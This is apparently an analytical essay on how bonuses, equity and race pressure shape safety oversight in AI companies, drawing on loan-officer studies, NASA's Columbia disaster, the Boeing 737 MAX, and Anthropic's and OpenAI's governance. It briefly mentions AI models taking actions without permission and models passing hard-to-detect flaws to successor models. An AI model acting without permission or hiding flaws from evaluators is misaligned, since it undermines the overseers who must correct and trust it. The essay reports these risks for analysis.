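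A small chance of inspection changes the result. With the effort level held fixed, a team that stands to receive 20 will take the safety step if the chance of inspection is about 9 per cent. At 50 the necessary chance is about 3 per cent, and at 100 it is about 1 per cent. The company needs fewer inspections when the team has more to lose. The case for weaker bonuses applies when, as in the earlier example, the worker keeps the capability bonus no matter what happens to checking. Here the team forfeits its pay if it neglects safety, so a company that wants to keep strong rewards for capability work could make them conditional on passing an inspection.

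In Fallah and Jordan's model, when inspections become more expensive, the best contract has fewer of them and higher pay. When the safety step itself becomes more expensive, pay also rises, but the best number of inspections may go up or down. If there are many agents who differ only in how much they cost to inspect, a principal with a limited budget may leave a large share of the expensive ones uninspected. Agents can therefore benefit from making themselves hard to inspect, which gives companies a reason to require good records from every team.

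Their inspector always finds out whether the agent took the safety step. An inspector at an AI company can confirm that a team ran the required tests, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests were good enough, especially for a kind of failure nobody has seen before. If staff learn to satisfy the inspector and do no more, the inspection becomes a distorted measure of the kind Baker describes.

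### How far to trust the model

Linear pay is a simplification, although Holmström and Milgrom showed in earlier work that it can be the best form of pay when someone adjusts their effort continuously and can see how they are doing. They consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit to stretching it beyond that. A promotion works differently, because someone just short of the required record has far more reason to finish one more launch than someone with no chance. The noise in the model also follows a bell curve, with small errors common and large ones rare in both directions, unlike a safety record in which a disaster follows years without incident.

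The example also assumes that the company knows g and the value of each task. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) shows how an employer could learn these values by offering different bonuses over many rounds and comparing them with the measured work and the benefit that followed. Workers' costs can differ, provided they all grow at the same known rate as effort increases. The method needs a measure of each task that is right on average and a record of the benefits. An AI company could collect both for capability work, but for checking it may have only a distorted measure and a record of many years without an incident.

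Holmström and Milgrom take inner motives as given, and so does the worked example. Kerr accepts that some employees will care about doing their job well without any formal reward, but he calls an employer who benefits from this "only a fortunate bystander". *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later research for going further and treating measurement and pay as sufficient to produce the behaviour an employer wants. If the worker's motive for checking in the example were 1.5 instead of 1, checking effort with a capability bonus of 1 would be 0.67, the same as it was originally with no bonus. Hiring people who care about safety, and treating their work as important, could therefore raise checking effort as much as redesigning their pay.

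Bonuses might also weaken these motives. Someone who used to check models because it seemed important may start to see checking as the part of the job the company doesn't value. If a capability bonus of 0.5 lowered the motive for checking from 1 to 0.8, checking effort would be 0.07 instead of 0.33.

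## What have banks, aircraft makers and NASA learned about rewarding speed?

Some of the best evidence comes from banks. A loan officer has much the same two tasks as the worker in the previous section's example: making loans to bring in business and checking applicants to prevent losses. Banks make thousands of similar decisions and learn within a year or so which were mistakes, so researchers can compare people who do the same job for different pay. The stakes in building aircraft and spacecraft are closer to those in AI companies, but most of the evidence there comes from inquiries into disasters.

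### Paying for volume

In 2004, one of the largest commercial banks in the United States paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. Other lenders in the area had begun to pay by results, and management decided to try this too. From January 2005, about half the officers in its New England division received 80 per cent of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer reached decisions. Management hoped that these officers would find new customers.

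*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compared the two groups using more than 30,000 applications handled by more than 130 officers in 2004 and 2005. The bank still had two personnel computer systems after a merger, and it gave the new pay to everyone on one of them, so the groups weren't chosen at random. But officers couldn't switch systems, and the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike in 2004. The salaried officers' results in 2005 are therefore a reasonable guide to how the others would have done without the bonus.

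Officers on the bonus made about 31 per cent more loans, and their average loan was about 15 per cent larger. They made more loans by approving a larger share of applicants, since neither the number nor the quality of applications rose measurably. They lent more than the customer had asked for in 17 per cent of cases, compared with about 3 per cent for the salaried officers. They also took about three days less over a decision that had usually taken about 40. The share of loans in default within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 4.3 per cent, an increase of about 28 per cent (the abstract gives 24 per cent). The bank didn't charge higher interest to make up for this.

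The bank had tried to protect itself. Officers could earn the bonus only if later reviews found no more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. A committee of the officer and the branch manager made each decision, and the manager's career depended on how well the loans turned out. Defaults rose anyway, probably in part because the manager and the reviewers relied on information the officer had collected. A release committee in an AI company also relies on evidence others have gathered, so it could have the same weakness.

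The bank's risk-management division followed the results every month, saw more defaults than it expected, and in early 2006 advised management to abolish the bonus. Management then put everyone back on a fixed salary.

Competition may explain why other banks kept paying for volume. In a model by Heider and Inderst (2012), stronger competition makes it more important for a bank to find customers. The bank's best response can be to lower its lending standards and pay loan officers mainly for volume, even though this leads to too much lending. A bank can therefore understand the damage and still choose to pay for volume. Similarly, an AI company that believes its rivals will launch first could reward speed even if it understands the harm this can do.

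### How far do people follow the money?

The American bank told its officers to look for customers, so it changed their job as well as their pay. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) isolated the effect of pay. They recruited 206 loan officers from commercial banks in India, with a median of ten years' experience, and showed them real past applications without revealing how the loans had turned out. In a session of about an hour, each officer judged six applications: four for loans that borrowers had repaid, one for a loan that had defaulted, and one that the original lender had rejected. The researchers assigned the pay schemes at random and recorded 14,369 decisions.

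The table gives the pay in rupees for each decision. The last column gives the highest probability of default at which an officer who cared only about the money would approve the loan, which is the equivalent of a release threshold.

| Pay scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reward for quality | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
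| Reward with penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0.33 |

Officers on the volume bonus had no financial reason to decline any application. The approval rate rose by about 8 percentage points from a base of 71 per cent, but officers still turned down roughly a fifth of applications. Cole and colleagues think this is because officers care about their reputations and careers. Consistent with this, younger officers, who have more of their careers ahead of them, read more of each file.

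Effort also varied between officers. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort read about 45 per cent more sections of a file than one at the 25th, while moving from the weak reward to the penalty scheme raised effort by only 23 per cent. This supports the previous section's point about inner motives, and suggests that whom an AI company hires as checkers may matter more than how it pays them.

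Under the penalty scheme, officers became 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, while their overall approvals fell by less than 4 points. They had become better at telling good loans from bad ones. In some sessions the researchers charged 3 rupees to open each extra section of a file, and officers facing the penalty bought about one more section than those on the weak reward. Profit per approved loan rose by about $150 to $175, or roughly 3 per cent of the median loan.

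The extra effort disappeared when the researchers paid the officers three months late. Officers under the penalty scheme opened 1.2 more sections than those on the weak reward when payment was immediate, but about 0.5 fewer when it was delayed. This is a problem for any AI company that wants to penalise a team for failures after release, because a serious fault might take much longer than three months to appear. However, delay may be useful for bonuses that reward volume. Officers who waited for their volume bonus approved just as many loans, and there is some evidence that those loans were more profitable. Paying launch bonuses late could therefore help an AI company, even if late penalties have little effect.

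These results come from short sessions with modest sums at stake, about one and a half times the officers' usual hourly wage. The officers had no customers to meet and no colleagues waiting for an answer, while most AI developers and overseers have both and work from much vaguer evidence than a loan file. The experiment shows that experienced professionals respond to pay when they judge risk, but we can't use its percentages to estimate how strongly an AI researcher would respond.

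### When rewards change the estimate

In the earlier example of a disputed release, developers and overseers agreed on the risk of a fault and disagreed only about how much risk to accept. The loan experiments suggest that rewards can also change people's estimates of risk.

Cole and colleagues asked officers to rate the quality of each loan from 0 to 100. They reminded them that the ratings had no effect on pay and that nobody running the experiment would review them. Officers on the volume bonus still gave the same loans better ratings. The difference was fairly small, at 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) in the main results, although the figure in the introduction is up to 0.3.

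Officers on the bonus may have looked less carefully and found fewer problems. They may also have worried about being seen to approve a loan they had rated badly, or wanted to believe the loans were good. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Whichever is right, a bank that relied on its officers' ratings would have thought its loans safer than they were. An AI company that asks developers to estimate the risk of their own model should expect a similar bias, even from developers who answer honestly.

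At the American bank, the distortion was harder to see. Economists distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as an impression from an interview. Agarwal and Ben-David found that officers on the bonus gave more weight to credit scores and less to their own risk ratings. The applicants they approved looked as creditworthy on paper as those the salaried officers approved, but more of them defaulted. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers on the bonus had ignored unfavourable soft information.

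They also built a statistical model from the 2004 loans, which were made under the old pay, and used it to predict defaults in 2005. It worked for the salaried officers' loans but failed for those of officers on the bonus. It failed mainly on unusually large loans, which were outside the range of the 2004 data.

Safety tests for AI systems could fail in the same way. Suppose a company finds that models that pass a certain test rarely cause trouble, and then starts rewarding teams for passing. The teams may produce models that pass but differ in other ways from the earlier ones, and the test will then predict trouble less well. A tester's unease after two weeks of working with a model is soft information, and a team in a hurry can easily leave it out of a report made up of test scores.

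### Stronger overseers and tighter targets

A company can also give its overseers more standing without changing how it pays its risk-takers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied 74 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies and built an index of how seriously each one took risk management. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the banking experience of the directors on the risk committee and how often the committee met.

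Companies that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that were central to the financial crisis, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 2000 to 2008, measuring tail risk by how badly a company's shares did on the stock market's worst days. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's index went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk the following year. In a later version of the study, covering 1995 to 2010, they found that companies with stronger risk management also earned a higher return on their assets, so caution doesn't seem to have cost them profits overall.

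No one assigned these companies their risk officers at random. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky securities, in which case the officer could get credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss this objection. They compare each company with itself over time, which removes any difference in culture that stays constant, and use the company's earlier history to allow for past risk affecting both. These methods help, but they can't fully rule out a board that becomes more cautious in both respects at once. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, raises a further doubt about copying the arrangement. When a law requires banks to have a risk officer, some may comply and treat the officer as a nuisance. (An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat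 gives stronger evidence on what makes a checker independent.)

For AI companies, the most useful part of the index may be its attention to pay and rank. Appointing a head of safety is easy. Making that person one of the company's five best-paid executives costs more, so it is better evidence that the other executives will have to listen.

Pressure can also come from a company-wide target. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied workplace injuries recorded by the American regulator between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates were roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher in companies whose profits just met or barely beat stock analysts' forecasts than in companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably.

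Strong business alone doesn't seem to explain the extra injuries, because we would then expect at least as many at companies that beat their forecasts comfortably. Caskey and Ozel found signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at the companies that just met their targets, which suggests that managers were trying to gain the last few cents of profit. The link between just meeting a forecast and higher injuries was weaker where unions were stronger, and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

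This is a correlation, and managers who strain to meet forecasts may run less safe workplaces for other reasons. It is relevant to AI companies because nobody in the study had to be paid to ignore safety, and a public target and a shortage of time or money could be enough to make work less safe. A promised launch date might affect testing in a similar way, although rushed tests are much harder to count than injuries.

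### Deadlines and dependent checkers

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. In its *Report* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated NASA's organisation and culture as causes of the accident alongside the foam.

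NASA had committed to completing a core part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and it gave managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had come off and struck one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers asked for an analysis but allowed further launches before it was finished. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue their requests. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe. The manager who chaired the team running the mission was also helping to prepare a later launch, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed.

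NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. The Board described them as present but passive in the discussions about the foam. It recommended putting shuttle safety staff under the direct authority of NASA headquarters, with separate funding, and setting up an independent technical authority.

The Board concluded that the deadline had influenced many decisions in the months before the launch and might well have subtly affected how managers handled the foam. The investigators based this judgement on emails and interviews with the people involved, but they could not compare NASA's decisions with those it would have made without a deadline.

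Boeing had a version of the same problem with its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving a false reading from a single sensor. The Democratic majority of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

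The committee found that Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new aircraft from Airbus. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed this training. Boeing staff therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor extension of an existing system. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a worry that calling MCAS new could lead to more certification work and more training.

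The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who represented the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. One of them agreed with the plan for describing MCAS. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these representatives knew, but didn't tell the regulator, that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic.

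An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegating checks to manufacturers' employees was sound and that the regulator should keep doing it. The regulator has relied on these employees for decades, during which flying has become far safer. It could hardly employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Boeing has since tied some of its staff's pay to safety, which changes their incentives without ending delegation.

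We know so much about Columbia and the 737 MAX because fatal accidents led to long investigations. Many successful projects also have tight deadlines, tight budgets and checkers paid by the people they check, but nobody investigates them as thoroughly. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much deadlines or dependent checkers raise the chance of an accident. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

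The inquiries show how bad decisions happen, which loan default rates can't. At NASA and Boeing, some people knew about or suspected the danger, but their concerns didn't reach anyone who would act on them. The loan studies provide the causal evidence that pay can change how experienced people judge risk. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, but the number of deaths in the disasters doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the loan studies.

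### Fewer failures and a changing product

The American bank could tell within a year that its bonus was a mistake, because enough loans had defaulted to measure the effect. Of the 3,680 loans made by officers on the bonus, 192 defaulted within twelve months. The bonus raised the default rate by 1.2 percentage points, so it caused about 44 of those defaults.

An AI company has far fewer events to count. In a hypothetical example, a company makes ten major releases a year, and a new launch bonus raises the chance of a serious failure from 2 to 2.5 per cent per release. The proportional increase is about the same as at the bank, but it would produce only one extra failure every 20 years on average. The company would almost certainly have changed its bonuses, and probably its whole business, before anyone could detect the effect.

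AI companies can count smaller failures instead, such as a model taking an action without permission. These are more common, and companies should learn what they can from them. But NASA had plenty of small failures too. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights for which NASA had pictures, and because those shuttles had all returned, managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. A record of near misses helps only if someone treats each one as a possible warning, and people with a launch date to meet have a reason to treat it as proof that the system can survive such failures.

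AI products also change much faster. Columbia first flew in 1981 and was on its 28th mission when it was lost. The 737 had been in service for about 50 years before the MAX. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in ways that the old one couldn't. Evidence about the old model then becomes less useful, much as the statistical model of defaults stopped working once officers made larger loans. A team may also have collected its bonus for one model and moved on to the next before anyone finds a serious fault in the first.

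Overseers therefore have to decide repeatedly how much of their old evidence still applies. Developers save time if overseers decide that nearly all of it does, just as Boeing saved money by presenting MCAS as part of a familiar system. But because AI companies release models often, they have more chances than NASA had to try different rewards and compare the results. A fair comparison would require keeping some tests the same across models, and those tests become less informative as the models improve.

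## What do the staff, leaders and owners of AI companies gain from speed?

The American bank dropped its lending bonus after about a year because its managers didn't want the bad loans that came with it. The economic models also assume that whoever sets the rewards wants the right balance and only has to find a way to pay for it. In an AI company, the people who set the rewards usually own shares, as do the developers and overseers they reward. The people setting the rewards may not want the balance that would be best for everyone else.

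### Equity for developers and overseers alike

AI companies give their staff a great deal of equity. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Anthropic extended equity well beyond its researchers. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that in 2024 the company advertised an administrative job that involved managing calendars and expense claims. The salary was up to $190,000, with equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

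Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) estimates that employees' holdings were worth about $232 billion at that price, or nearly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees, excluding the seven founders.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how this wealth is distributed, and outside estimates vary. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million in equity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra had earlier estimated roughly 2,800 people, including former staff, counting only vested equity, which employees have worked long enough to keep.

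How many shares an employee holds depends a good deal on when they joined. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, thinks joining early matters more than seniority. A tester and a developer with equal holdings gain equally when the share price rises, and the tester gets no extra return on those shares for finding a flaw.

Equity should therefore bring the two groups' incentives closer together. In the earlier example, the company earned $10 million from a sound release and lost $90 million from a faulty one. Suppose both teams now hold equity that changes their reward by 0.1 for each million dollars the company gains or loses. A sound release then adds 1 to each team's reward, and a faulty one subtracts 9.

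| | Release threshold without equity | Release threshold with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Overseers | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Company | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Developers have become more careful and overseers more willing to release, and they now disagree about far fewer models. This is a benefit if 0.10 is the right threshold. But suppose a faulty release also does $900 million of harm to people outside the company, which the company never pays for. If everyone's losses count, the threshold should be 10 / (10 + 990), or 0.01. The overseers were close to that before equity moved them away from it. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that costs the public ten times the company's value costs them no more than an ordinary bankruptcy.

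On the other hand, employees with most of their wealth in one company have more to fear from a scandal than a diversified investor does. Whether they fear scandal more than delay probably depends on which seems more likely to lower the share price. If an overseer's objection delays a launch and the price falls by 1 per cent, an employee with the average holding loses about $440,000, and so do colleagues with similar holdings. The accident that the objection might have prevented is much less certain than that loss.

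Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged, according to Mint. An employee who hopes to fund safety research this way still has a reason to want a high share price.

Companies could offset some of the incentive for speed by making other rewards depend on safety. Microsoft did this for cybersecurity in 2024, when it tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security and made security part of every employee's performance review. That policy was a response to attacks on Microsoft's own systems, and it doesn't reward anyone for finding out that a new AI model is dangerous. An AI company copying it would also have to make the reward large enough to matter compared with $44 million in shares.

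### A developer who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He therefore had a financial reason to stay. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training. He was thus a developer, and his job gave him no particular reason to look for danger.

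"If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. But he also said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals. His account is evidence of what at least one developer feared the pressure would do, but it doesn't establish that anybody skipped a test. He still held equity in OpenAI, which the industry-wide slowdown he wanted could well have made less valuable.

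Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A senior overseer could evidently say this in public and keep his job, which counts in favour of Anthropic's culture.

Neither man's conduct shows how most staff respond to their equity. Benson said few employees had left Anthropic, and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. His company trades in such shares, so he may be inclined to stress their value. People may also have stayed because they liked the work, or because they thought they could do more about safety from inside. The listing could somewhat reduce the financial pressure on staff, since they could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 per cent after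 the next financial results. Someone who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can object to a launch, or resign, with less personal risk.

### Founders, a trust and a foundation

Public shareholders have little power to demand faster releases from Anthropic. The seven founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. That share has no economic rights either, so the trust doesn't gain financially when the company grows.

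Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance investors' interests with a wider public benefit. It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

The founders' share was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a listing. In the first draft, the trust alone had control. The share has no fixed expiry date, and if the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the other shareholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. People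 with a very large financial interest in the share price would then have the final say over a body with no financial interest in it.

Each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. The company's leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which greatly reduces their potential personal gain, but a founder would still keep nearly $4 billion. Other executives also have large stakes. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024, worth roughly $1 billion before costs and taxes at the price range announced shortly before the listing.

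Protection from shareholders doesn't necessarily make a company safer, because shareholders sometimes want more caution than its leaders do. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Founder control lets Anthropic's leaders ignore investors who want a launch this month, but also any who want a delay.

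According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the plan is for the founders' voting share to disappear when they have gone and for directors to then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly. The board's safety and risk committee currently consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

OpenAI adopted a similar structure in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than a duty to balance the two. But the foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company's equity, and its charitable budget depends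 largely on the value of that equity. Anthropic's trust has no such stake. In both companies, the directors still have to decide what counts as a safety matter.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company described the returns on its safety investment as unclear and did not say how much it spent. Anthropic had separately disclosed what share of its research computing went to safety. Its funds were large in absolute terms, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, although it had also committed itself to several hundred billion dollars of future computing.

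The company was much clearer about the financial benefits of new models. It told investors that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Its description of its own finances is another example of progress being easier to see than prevention.

Anthropic listed its culture among its advantages and called capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". Under the multitask model, the two can reinforce each other in the product even if they don't in the work of building it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

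Anthropic also warned investors about using its own models to build later ones. It wrote that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One model could pass its flaws to the next, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Yet Mowshowitz reads this kind of automation as the core of the company's business plan, because Anthropic also told investors that without it, the company would lose to its rivals. David Hsu, a professor of management, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

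Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so 93 pages of warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will act on them. The statements about revenue are more informative, because they describe how the company expects to make money.

### What a race does to a careful leader

Even a leader with no shares might reward speed if a rival is close behind. In the earlier example, holding back a release cost the company nothing. Suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model, and waiting would lose the company $20 million in customers who switch and don't come back. The company's threshold is now (10 + 20) / (10 + 90), or 0.30. Its chief executive dislikes faults as much as before but will approve a release that is three times as risky. The chief executive therefore has good reason to promote developers who finish early, and will find overseers with a threshold of 0.02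 even more frustrating.

Even a leader who cares only about harm to the public, and not about profit, can have a reason to release a model that she would hold back if nobody else were building one. She might think that her model has a 4 per cent chance of a serious fault and her rival's has a 5 per cent chance. Launching would then lower the risk to the public if it kept the rival's model off the market. But if both models reach the public and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 8.8 per cent, so her launch adds to the risk. Her reasoning also depends on her own estimate of 4 per cent, which may be biased in her favour, like the loan officers' ratings of the loans they were paid to approve.

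In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more dangerous. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the example, a company with a long lead loses no customers by waiting, so it keeps its threshold of 0.10, while a company without a lead raises its threshold to 0.30.

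Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

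Both policies have a reasonable defence. If only the careful companies stop, the least careful one leads the field, and the public may be no safer. A company may also break a promise to stop alone once keeping it becomes expensive. But each company can treat another's lower standards as a reason to lower its own. The change also weakens overseers inside Anthropic. Under the old promise, they could stop development by showing that the safeguards were inadequate. Now they may also have to argue about how far behind the competition is, and developers and sales staff are likely to know more about that.

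### Appeals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, echoed the call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Coxon also wanted companies to coordinate, and suggested they might need to stop improving their models' capabilities for a while.

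Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A leader in the example could sincerely hold both positions, though critics may find them hypocritical. A company that waits alone loses its customers, but if every company waits, nobody loses the $20 million and the threshold returns to 0.10. Each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping to such an agreement, since any of them could gain by launching early. The agreement would also only restore the old threshold, which was already too high once we counted harm to outsiders.

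A company can evidently wait on its own when the evidence against a model is bad enough, which in the example means an estimate above 0.30. OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, in the same week that Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing amid the growing safety risks. Some analysts told Reuters that no leading company would slow down when doing so risked giving rivals an advantage, but that claim is too strong.

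### A race to the top?

Anthropic describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful one succeeds commercially. It told investors that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. In the example, this could happen if customers were so wary that a faulty release cost the company $290 million instead of $90 million. Its threshold would then be (10 + 20) / (10 + 290), which is 0.10 again, even with a rival close behind.

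Customers can hurt Anthropic quickly by leaving, and they can leave as easily for a more capable model as over a safety failure. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither has a long-term contract. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers reacted to a difference in quality within about three months.

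Liability also raises the cost of faults, although the Meta settlement came only after years of dispute. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that a serious incident at any company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. This shared risk gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it also means that a careless company would bear only part of the consequences of its own accident, because careful companies would share them.

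Amodei can point to choices that cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin in which Amodei listed a delay to the Mythos model, very aggressive filtering of dangerous biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. By contrast, Calvin's list included the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy and heavy spending on automating AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The examples are still better evidence of concern for safety than a statement of values, because a company indifferent to safety would have had less reason to make the same choices.

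Recruitment was probably Anthropic's strongest commercial reason to be careful in its early years. Nolan reports that most of its first employees came from the AI safety community and joined because of its founding mission. By November 2026, some prominent members of that community had broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". By then Anthropic had grown from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300, with equity as one of its main recruiting tools. A reputation for safety still helps it hire people who care about safety, but the amount of equity it offers means it can also fill jobs with people who don't.

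## What happens in AI companies when speed and oversight pull apart?

Companies whose staff gain from speed might still give overseers everything they need, so we can't tell from incentives alone how disputes end. The public record helps somewhat. It mostly concerns OpenAI and consists of company statements, press reports that often rely on unnamed staff, and claims by former employees. A company has legal reasons not to publish anything false about an incident, but it chooses what to leave out. Former employees know what happened to their own team but may not know why leaders refused its requests.

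### Promises and measurements of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products. The same month, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people in reporting that the team had never come close to getting 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

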